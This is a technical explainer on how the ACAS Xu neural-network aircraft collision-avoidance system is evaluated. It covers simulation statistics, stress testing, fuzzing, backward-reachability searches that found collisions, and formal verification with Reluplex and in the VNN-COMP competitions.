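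The risk ratio is P(NMAC) with the system divided by P(NMAC) without it. In the invented example above, it is 15 / 100 = 0.15. The estimate that TCAS on one aircraft reduces risk by a factor of about eight corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.13. Katz and colleagues also give a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carry TCAS and respond to it, or a risk ratio of 0.016.

The published ACAS Xu results include no simulations without a collision-avoidance system, so they do not give a risk ratio. They can show whether a network does better or worse than the table, but not how much collision risk either one removes. They also do not give collisions per flight hour, which would require knowing how often such encounters occur. For US traffic in contact with air traffic control, Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated one encounter every 48 flight hours, most of them harmless.

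Designers have to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Alerting earlier leaves more room to turn, but it also produces more unnecessary alerts, because many aircraft that look threatening a minute ahead would have passed safely. Frequent false alarms can eventually reduce safety too, because pilots who stop trusting a system may ignore its advisories. A simulation doesn't capture this effect if its model of pilot response stays the same however often the system alerts. Katz and colleagues report that developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulations and adjustments to the logic.

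### The 1.5-million-encounter test

Julian, Lopez and colleagues compared the table with the single large network and with several versions of the folded table, the alternative compression method that uses symmetries. Each encounter had a weight for its relative probability. These are the results for the table, the network and three of the folded tables:

| Version | P(NMAC) | P(Alert) | P(Reversal) |
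|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Folded table, 813 MB | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Folded table, 447 MB | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.653 | 0.0068 |
| Folded table, 173 MB | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.626 | 0.0118 |
| Neural network, 2.4 MB | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 | 0.0069 |

The network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it copied, with 4% fewer alerts and 7% fewer reversals. The 447 MB folded table achieved a similar reduction in collisions but alerted 18% more often, as fewer collisions usually come with more alerts. The 173 MB version alerted 13% more often without reducing collisions, because its extra alerts came in the wrong places.

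A network can evidently perform better than the table it copies. Julian, Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the states between grid points, where the network's smoother scores sometimes lead it to alert earlier than the table. In one encounter they plotted, both systems advised a left turn, but the network did so sooner, and the aircraft following it passed safely in front of the intruder. The aircraft following the table turned too late, tried to reverse and pass behind, and had a near mid-air collision.

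This explanation is plausible, but the network's advisories also differ from the table's at about 2% of the grid points, and some of those differences could improve the results by chance. Testing the table with smooth interpolation between grid points would have separated the two causes.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues also warn that the encounter set concentrates on near misses. Alerting earlier often leads to more unnecessary alerts, so the lower alert rate might not hold in a broader set of encounters. The figure of 0.53 is also not the rate at which a pilot would receive alerts in ordinary flight.

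### The 10-million-encounter test

In the second test, Julian and colleagues compared three successive versions of the 45-network array with the table, which by then had been revised to reduce split advisories. The first version was the original array, the second was retrained without the clear-of-conflict penalty, and the third was trained to account for the online costs as well.

| Version | P(NMAC) | P(Alert) | P(Reversal) | P(Split) |
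|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First array | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Penalty removed | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Online costs included | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first array had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table and 76% more reversals, although it alerted 15% less often. Each change in training brought all four measures closer to the table's. This made splits worse, since the first array had the fewest, but the final version still has 17% fewer than the table.

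Julian and colleagues conclude that the final version outperforms the table on every measure except reversals, which rise by 16%, an increase they call slight. They also show two encounters in which the table has a near mid-air collision and the network avoids one. The network alerts seven seconds earlier in the first encounter and turns the other way in the second. In another run, ten aircraft all followed the networks for 80 seconds and stayed at least 5,564 ft apart. That run shows that combining scores for several intruders can work, but a single random arrangement is not enough to estimate how often it fails.

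The two tests are not comparable because both the table and the number of encounters changed between them. The rise in the table's reversal probability from 0.007 to 0.027 may be due to its new scores, the new encounters or both.

### How much of the difference is luck?

If every encounter had equal weight, the table's P(NMAC) in the second test would correspond to 1,472 near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters. Another 10 million encounters from the same model would give a slightly different number. For rare, independent events, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here 38. The standard error of the difference between two independent counts is the square root of their sum:

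| Network | Collisions, network | Collisions, table | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 network | 191 | 232 | −41 | 21 | 2.0 |
| First array | 1,846 | 1,472 | +374 | 58 | 6.5 |
| Penalty removed | 1,564 | 1,472 | +92 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Online costs included | 1,451 | 1,472 | −21 | 54 | 0.4 |

Two equally safe systems would differ by more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. By this standard, the first array was clearly worse than the table. The final version's advantage of 21 collisions is well within sampling error, and its true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% lower to 6% higher than the table's. Showing that a difference this small is real would have required about 265 million encounters. Even the 18% improvement in the first test is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

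The evidence that the final networks reverse more often is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent more collisions. Reversals occurred in about 314,000 encounters instead of 270,000, and chance would explain a difference of only one or two thousand.

Real tests differ from this calculation in two ways. First, the table and the networks were tested on the same encounters, so their results are not independent. Only encounters that end in a collision with one system but not the other help show which is safer, and the standard error of the difference in collisions is the square root of the number of such encounters. Suppose 1,000 encounters ended in a collision with both the table and the final version. Another 472 then did so with the table alone and 451 with the network alone, which gives a standard error of 30, so the difference of 21 is still less than one standard error. It would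 reach two standard errors only if the two systems shared more than about 1,400 collisions, or 95% of the table's total. Pairing the results in this way can only strengthen the evidence that the first array was worse than the table.

Julian and colleagues plot only encounters in which the network avoids a collision and the table does not. Since the final collision totals are almost equal, there must be nearly as many encounters in which the table avoids a collision and the network does not. Someone deciding whether to replace the table would want to see these too, because the replacement would cause those collisions. The paired counts would also show how many encounters of each kind there were.

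The other departure is the weighting, which can make the estimates either more or less precise. In the example with close and distant encounters, there were 251 collisions, which sounds like enough for an error of about 6%. But the single distant collision counts as much as 99 close ones and makes up 28% of the estimate. With weights, the standard error of the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

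$$\sqrt{250 \times 0.02^2 + 1.98^2} \approx 2.0$$

The weighted total is 6.98, so the error is 29%, about the same as for 12 equally weighted collisions. Without the distant collision, the estimate would have been 28% lower and looked far more precise than it was.

Simulating many dangerous encounters can also make the results more precise than the table above suggests. In the second test, it may have produced far more than 1,472 actual collisions, each with a small weight. If a few heavily weighted encounters dominated instead, the results would be less precise. Even the first array's 6.5 standard errors would fall to about two if the collisions carried only as much information as a tenth of their nominal number. The published results give no standard errors, so readers cannot tell which case applies. A list of the encounters where the table and the network had different outcomes, with their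 weights, would show which one does.

### How the result depends on the traffic and the response

The second test supports only the claim that, on average, the final networks performed about as well as the table for one distribution of encounters and one way of responding to advisories. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, show how much the distribution matters. They simulated the public 50-unit networks, drawing speeds and headings uniformly from the whole permitted range instead of from radar data. The aircraft started about ten nautical miles apart at the same altitude, with no sensor noise or response delay.

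When the intruder flew straight, the aircraft came within 500 ft in 8 of a million runs. When it turned steadily, they came that close in 411 to 599 of a million, depending on the direction and rate of the turn. (Sheikhi and Bak label the published figures, such as 0.0008, both as percentages and as collisions per million, but only percentages make sense, since a million runs cannot contain a fraction of a collision.) The networks were identical in all these runs, so the 50- to 75-fold increase in the collision rate came from the intruder's behavior. A collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ therefore depends as much on the simulated traffic as on the network.

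This is a particular concern for ACAS Xu because radar-based models mostly describe aircraft with pilots on board. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that their 2008 data contain few unmanned aircraft, if any. They expect the model to suit unmanned aircraft that fly and respond to controllers like other traffic, but say it would need adjusting for those that don't.

Lincoln Laboratory has since extended its models. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) cites a second version of the correlated model from 2018. In *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (2022), Weinert, Underhill and colleagues added aircraft that take off or land in a straight line near an airfield. Unmanned aircraft remain harder to model from experience. According to Katz and colleagues, maps of infrastructure are one source for modelling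 small unmanned aircraft, and designers must rely on expert judgement where a new type of aircraft has too little traffic to measure.

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* gives risk ratios for each type of aircraft as well as overall, so an operator elsewhere can apply them to a different mix of traffic. The ACAS Xu tests give only overall figures, which could hide that a network does better in common encounters and worse in unusual ones.

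The simulation results also depend on how pilots' responses to advisories are modeled. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that the usual models give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter, which can underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are less likely to respond. They used radar recordings of TCAS encounters to build a model in which the chance of a response depends on the encounter. An autopilot would respond more predictably, but a remote pilot might not.

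*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) varies the response delay for ACAS Xu itself. It uses CAVEAT, a simulator developed for EUROCONTROL, to compare ACAS Xu with a controller that plans ahead using the intruder's intentions. In scenarios without sensor errors and with an automatic or quick response, neither system had a near mid-air collision. ACAS Xu failed to keep a wider safety distance in 12.5% of these scenarios, while the new controller always kept it. The absence of collisions is evidence of very low risk only if the number of encounters is large. A test needs about 20,000 encounters without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

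Engineers can check the simulator against flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. Such flights can reveal an unrealistic sensor or response model, but there are far too few of them to measure a collision probability.

A test of 10 million simulated encounters can miss a serious fault, even if the simulator is realistic. If aircraft reach a faulty region of the network's input space once in 50 million encounters on average, the test has an 82% chance of never reaching it.

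## Which collisions do random simulations miss?

A run of simulations without a collision shows only that collisions are rare in the simulated traffic. If each encounter has a probability *p* of ending in a near mid-air collision, the chance that *n* independent encounters all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%:

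$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} < 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad p > \frac{3}{n}$$

A fault that never appears in 10 million simulated encounters could still cause a near mid-air collision in up to 3 of every 10 million encounters. At one encounter every 48 flight hours, the rate estimated from US radar data, that would be one near mid-air collision every 160 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so the fault could cause a near mid-air collision about once every two years.

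The average collision rate can also fall while the system causes more collisions. In the invented example from the previous section, the system failed to prevent 10 of 100 collisions and caused 5 others, for a risk ratio of 0.15. Suppose a revised version prevents all but 4 of the 100 but causes 8 others. The risk ratio falls to 0.12, although three more crews have a near mid-air collision because they followed the system's advice.

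### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers can also search for collisions deliberately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Finding just any collision is of little use, because almost every system fails if the other aircraft behaves badly enough. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa that used score tables rather than neural networks.

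They pose the search as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that produces the score tables. When designers compute a table, the program chooses the advisories and chance determines how the aircraft move. In the stress test, the advisory logic is fixed and the search program chooses the movements. Each second, it picks how the pilots climb, turn and accelerate when they are not following an advisory. Its reward is

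$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the chosen movement, *p*(*x* | *s*) is its likelihood in state *s* under the encounter model, and *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The penalty −*d* lets the program rank failed attempts by how close they came to a collision. The collision reward *R*_E has to be large enough that any collision scores higher than any miss.

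The logarithms make the program select more likely collisions. Suppose one path to a collision involves two manoeuvres with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and another involves two with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The logarithms add up to −3.9 for the first path and −5.3 for the second. The program selects the first, which has an overall probability of 0.02, compared with 0.005 for the second.

The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software, so the researchers could not read or set its internal state. Their program instead controls the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same situation, and the program can try a different continuation from there. It builds a tree of these choices and returns most often to branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.

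The aircraft carried ACAS X, the sensors had no errors, and the pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and every later one after three. The program found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Because the program chose the pilots' movements to cause collisions, these figures are not collision rates. A collision might still have been possible in the encounters where it found none.

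In several of the two-aircraft collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an advisory but before the pilots reacted, so an aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other one. Others happened only when a pilot manoeuvred against an advisory before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly towards the other aircraft. The researchers considered such behaviour extremely unlikely.

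One three-aircraft failure pointed to a design flaw. ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs, with one telling the other not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they avoid it. In this encounter, all three received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and collided. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

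Lee and colleagues also ran random simulations on 100 two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time as their search. The random simulations found no near mid-air collisions.

### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

In large sets of random encounters, ACAS Xa had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, depending on the set. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS Xa had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. They ran two simulators in parallel on the same random seeds, one with each system, and rewarded the search program when it found such an encounter.

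The researchers searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. Those 28 paths came from 10 starting situations. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 paths from 22 starting situations in which only TCAS failed.

In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 4,800 ft per minute. TCAS alerted both aircraft early enough to avoid a collision, but ACAS X alerted too late for the climbing aircraft to level off. This failure resulted from a deliberate choice, because alerting late is one of the ways ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts.

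The ratio of 39 to 28 is weak evidence of relative risk, because a program that searches for failures does not sample them at their natural frequency, and several of its paths share a starting situation. The researchers still found it reassuring that their counts favoured ACAS X, as the random tests had. The method is useful because it finds individual encounters that designers can inspect. Engineers with access to both a network and its table could also use it to find encounters in which only the network fails.

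### A search of the neural networks

*MDPFuzz* (2021) describes a directed search for collisions in a neural version of ACAS Xu with 45 networks. The search begins with random starting positions and speeds and changes them slightly. It keeps a change if the resulting flight scores worse than before or passes through unfamiliar states. Over three 12-hour runs, it tried about 161,500 changes and found 136 collisions per run on average. Two hours of random sampling beforehand had produced almost none.

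The researchers then retrained the networks on 13,600 moments from the collision runs, which they labelled by hand with advisories that would have avoided the collision, and an equal number of moments from randomly sampled runs. A new 12-hour search found 29 collisions, compared with 139 before the retraining. The average score on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, so it would not have revealed the original faults or the repair.

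### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the public 50-unit ACAS Xu networks are safe. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out every turn immediately and exactly. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these conditions cannot be safe in general.

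Aircraft can be in infinitely many states, so it is impossible to check each one. Bak and Tran therefore use state quantisation, in which a program rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Their first grid had steps of 500 ft, 100 ft per second and 1.5 degrees. Rounding leaves the network with a finite number of possible inputs, so the program can run it on each of them.

Most starting positions never lead to a collision, so the program begins with the collisions and works backwards:

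1. It divides all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups. The intruder always sits at the centre, flying east. There are 4 cells for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the ownship's heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical cases (always at the same altitude, or losing vertical separation as they meet). Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 groups.
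2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and discards any state in which they would have given different advice.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

If no trail reaches that distance, the rounded system is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter forwards from its starting point using the original network without rounding. A near mid-air collision in this simulation is a failure of the original network. Otherwise, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

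On a server with 128 virtual processors, they usually found a genuine failure in less than a minute. They published four in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Final distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still meet |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | The network turns the ownship into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
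| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 499 ft | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the ownship keeps turning right until they meet |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | The advice switches from left to right as the intruder passes directly behind |

### The tail chase

In the second encounter, the intruder starts about 61,500 ft away, behind the ownship and to its left. It is flying almost ten times as fast, on a course that will take it past the ownship's right side.

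| Second | Distance between the aircraft | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 61,462 to 55,528 ft | Clear of conflict |
| 8–54 | 54,540 to 8,639 ft | Weak right |
| 55–58 | 7,604 to 4,473 ft | Strong right |
| 59–60 | 3,418 to 2,359 ft | Weak right |
| 61–62 | 1,299 to 254 ft | Strong right |

When the first turn advisory comes, the intruder's path lies about 2,400 ft to the ownship's right, and the ownship is already moving away from that path. The aircraft would have passed about 4,250 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight, according to the closest-approach formula from the section on compression. Instead, the network turns the ownship right by 88.5 degrees, into the intruder's path.

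The aircraft would have been safe without the system, so the system causes this collision. Bak and Tran use the case to criticise evaluations that compare only the number of near mid-air collisions with and without a system.

### The angle that wraps round

The fourth encounter has much more ordinary speeds, about 66 knots for the ownship and 231 knots for the intruder. The network advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds while the intruder gradually moves behind the ownship. At second 141, the intruder's bearing is −179.29°, and one second later it is 179.39°. The true change is just over one degree, but the number the network receives jumps from one end of its range to the other. The network then switches its advice to a strong right turn and keeps it there until the aircraft have a near mid-air collision.

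Bak and Tran call the jump a likely cause, and the positions in their trace support this. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the aircraft would have passed about 700 ft apart, outside the 500 ft limit. The right turn takes the ownship back across the intruder's path. The bearing also wraps round at second 18 of the tail chase, but the advice does not change, so the jump is not always harmful. The sine and cosine inputs that Christensen and colleagues suggest for HorizontalCAS would remove the jump.

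### What random simulation finds in the same networks

Bak and Tran also tested the networks with random encounters under the same ideal conditions. They drew every speed and angle uniformly from its full range and started the aircraft just outside the system's range. For each vertical case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number per batch as in the 2016 compression test.

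| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, random runs | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When vertical separation is changing, the aircraft collide only if they meet horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude, which rarely happens by chance. The 150 million runs of this kind produced about seven collisions in total, so a single batch of 1.5 million would contain none about 93% of the time. An engineer with a collision-free batch could correctly claim that the collision probability is below 2 in a million without having learned anything about the fault.

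The random runs at the same altitude also found only one kind of failure, a collision between a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. The ownship averaged 133 ft per second and the intruder 998 ft per second, and the slowest intruder flew at 928 ft per second. (Bak and Tran's text describes the intruder as slow and the ownship as fast, but their figures show the opposite.) The networks can also fail against slower intruders, as in the wrap-around case, where the intruder flies at 390 ft per second. Someone who had only the random results might miss this.

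Bak and Tran's rate of 17.07 per 1.5 million, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, is less than a tenth of the rates in the compression tests, but the rates are not comparable because the encounters were sampled differently. Bak and Tran sampled uniformly, while the compression tests drew encounters from a model of aircraft already near each other.

### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second and a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, and none could be traced back to a possible starting position. The rounded system is therefore safe in this speed range, under the same ideal conditions.

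The range is narrow, at about 590 to 710 knots. Few unmanned aircraft can fly that fast, and the failure at 964 ft per second lies just below the range. The proof also covers only the rounded system, and Bak and Tran say the original network could still be unsafe. An aircraft could use the rounded version instead, though rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse.

The program could also miss a near mid-air collision because it checks for one only once a second. The collision zone is 1,000 ft across, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by 2,000 ft in that time, so they could pass through the zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but the published proof does not include this step.

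They also ran the method at a single pair of speeds, 200 ft per second for the ownship and 185 ft per second for the intruder. The rounded system passed, and the check took about a minute, but the same networks fail at many other speeds.

### Are the failures avoidable, and do they matter for the real system?

A defender of the networks could reply that no system prevents every collision. ACAS X takes this into account. Katz and colleagues show a simplified vertical policy that issues no advisory when a collision is imminent and neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it, because an alert would incur a penalty and achieve nothing. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a faster intruder can also force a collision, whatever the system advises, if it keeps turning towards the ownship.

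This reply does not explain the failures Bak and Tran published, in which the intruder flies straight and starts ten nautical miles away. To avoid the collision, the ownship only had to keep flying straight in the tail chase and continue its turn in the wrap-around case. In the 964 ft per second case, Bak and Tran judge that the ownship could have avoided the collision by not turning right in the last few seconds.

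The remaining collision appears avoidable, even though the network reacts as soon as the intruder comes into range. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range. But when the network first advised a turn, the intruder's path was still about 6,200 ft from the ownship, which can fly a circle with a radius of 2,700 ft in a strong turn. A sustained strong left turn would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 ft from that path, but the network advised a weak right turn for 36 seconds. *MDPFuzz* likewise reports that every collision in its search was avoidable, though it does not explain in detail how the researchers established this for ACAS Xu.

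A stronger objection is that these are early prototype networks running without the rest of the system. The comparison with later tables showed that the 45 networks are a poor guide to the current standard, although *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them to compare verification tools. The complete ACAS Xu system also applies online costs, can coordinate with an equipped intruder, and issues vertical advisories. A timely climb could have prevented any of the three collisions in which the aircraft were at the same altitude. The failures therefore do not show that an aircraft carrying the standardised system would collide in these encounters.

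These results also do not show that compression caused every fault. The wrap-around failure probably came from the network, because the table should give two nearly identical positions similar scores. The tail chase could have come from either the network or the table. Bak and Tran did not have the table, so they could not replay the encounter with it. If the table gives the same right turns, a network that copied it perfectly would lead to the same collision.

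## What can be proved about the networks, and under which assumptions?

Unlike a search, a proof covers every input in a stated range, including those between the table's grid points. Bak and Tran obtained such a proof for very fast aircraft by rounding the networks' inputs. Others have proved properties of the networks without rounding.

Some proofs concern open-loop properties, which describe the network's output for a given range of inputs in a single evaluation. Others concern closed-loop safety, which means that no near mid-air collision occurs when an aircraft follows the network's advice second after second.

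### How a solver looks for a violating input

For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes on its sum ("active") or gives zero ("inactive"). With that pattern fixed, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and each combination of active and inactive units gives one linear piece. *Reluplex* illustrates this with a network that has one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

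$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

For positive *x* only the first unit is active, and *y* = *x*. For negative *x* only the second is active, and *y* = −*x*.

Standard methods can quickly decide whether any input within a single piece violates a linear property. But a network can have too many pieces to check one by one, since the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off states. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

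The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It starts from arbitrary values and repairs one broken rule at a time, and it may break the ReLU rule temporarily along the way. Suppose the property is that *y* stays below 0.5 whenever *x* lies between 0 and 1. The solver then looks for a violation, meaning an *x* in that range with *y* of at least 0.5:

| Step | *x* | Unit 1 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 in | Unit 2 out | *y* | Rule still broken |
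|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* must be at least 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *y* must equal the sum of the outputs |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1 must obey the ReLU rule |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1's input must equal *x* |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 2's input must equal −*x* |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

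The input *x* = 0.5 violates the property, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it.

Proving that a property holds takes more work. Suppose the property is that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is at most 1, so simple bounds show only that *y* is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is active, *x* is not negative, so the second unit outputs zero and *y* is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, it outputs zero, and *y* is again at most 1. So the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

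On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver split on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### The ten properties

The researchers wrote ten properties for the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. In these networks, the lowest score is best. Directions are relative to the ownship. Times are totals for the networks on which the solver finished.

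| | Property in plain words | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of clear of conflict is no worse than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situations, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | For an intruder close ahead and approaching head-on, the network never advises clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
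| 4 | For a slower intruder close ahead and flying the same way, the network never advises clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 3 |
| 5 | For a very close intruder approaching from the left, the network advises strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | For an intruder at least 12,000 ft away and well to one side, the network advises clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | With 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
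| 8 | With 100 seconds left and a previous weak left, the network advises weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | After a weak right, a nearby intruder ahead to the right makes the network switch to strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | After a strong left, the network advises clear of conflict for an intruder at least 36,000 ft away | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Altogether the solver proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found a violation in 36 and timed out on 5.

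When the solver finds a violation, either the network or the property may be at fault, and the researchers have to decide which. For property 8, the network's output on the violating input differed from the lookup table's, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable and rejected the requirement. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

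The result for property 2 also shows that property 1 is a weak requirement. Both properties cover the same inputs. On at least 31 networks, the solver proved that the clear-of-conflict score never passes the threshold, but also found an input where that score is the worst of the five. A network can therefore satisfy property 1 and still advise a turn to avoid a slow aircraft nine nautical miles away.

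### What the proved properties cover

The formal properties are narrower than their plain-language descriptions. Property 6 concerns distant intruders, but it covers only those whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the ownship's. Property 3 applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, within narrow ranges for both angles and at high speeds for both aircraft. Multiplying together the fraction of each input's full range that Property 3 covers gives about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers a network's entire input space, and the solver ran out of time on it.

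Some properties also apply where the advice can make little difference. In property 3, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 ft per second and come within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn would move the ownship less than 20 ft sideways in that time. If the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, no turn can prevent the near mid-air collision, and if they will not lose it for another five seconds, they will have passed each other by then.

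In property 5, the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are 250 to 400 ft apart, so the near mid-air collision has already happened. Advising a turn away from the intruder is still sensible because it might prevent contact, but a proof of this property cannot show that the network prevents near mid-air collisions. Property 4 is more useful for that, because the ownship has 2 to 6.5 seconds before it comes within 500 ft of the slower aircraft ahead.

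These properties are sanity checks. A violation can reveal a badly trained network, as the violation of property 8 did, but satisfying all ten would provide little evidence about how a network behaves in most encounters.

### How far solvers have come

The ten properties have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ran them as 186 instances, with properties 1 to 4 tested on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network. Tools had 116 seconds per instance. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per proof of property 1, although on different hardware.

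A "violated" result in the competition does not always indicate a fault in the network. The competition tests properties 3 and 4 on three networks that the original tests left out. These networks apply when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Clear of conflict may well be the right advisory in that situation, because fast aircraft that are close together will be far apart again a minute later.

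α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. These totals combine ACAS Xu with 23 other benchmarks, many of which use far larger networks, so they are not a success rate for ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranked α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to bound each layer's outputs with linear functions, and it splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, much as in the example with *x* between −1 and 1.

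In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect or unsupported results, a tool called nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Running the network on a supposed counterexample easily exposes a false claim of a violation, but a false claim that a property holds is harder to detect unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

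Rounding in computer arithmetic is one source of error. *Reluplex* used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed, with safeguards against accumulated error, but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee correct results. The competition organisers warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary can appear or disappear depending on which software runs the network. A manufacturer would therefore need to show that a proof about the mathematical network also holds for the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer.

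### Small changes in the input

Local robustness is a different kind of open-loop property that requires no judgement about which manoeuvre is right. A network is locally robust at an input if every sufficiently similar input leads to the same advisory. The Reluplex researchers checked this around five arbitrary inputs of one network. Around some of them, the solver proved that the advisory stays the same within the largest distance tested, while around others it found a different advisory at a much smaller distance.

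Every policy has boundaries where the best advisory changes, so a change of advisory is not necessarily an error. Irfan and colleagues allowed for this when checking their networks for small unmanned aircraft. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory in the table into boxes, which left out the gaps between points with different advisories. A verification tool then checked whether the network gave the table's advisory everywhere inside each box. If the network did not, they divided the box and measured how much of its volume passed.

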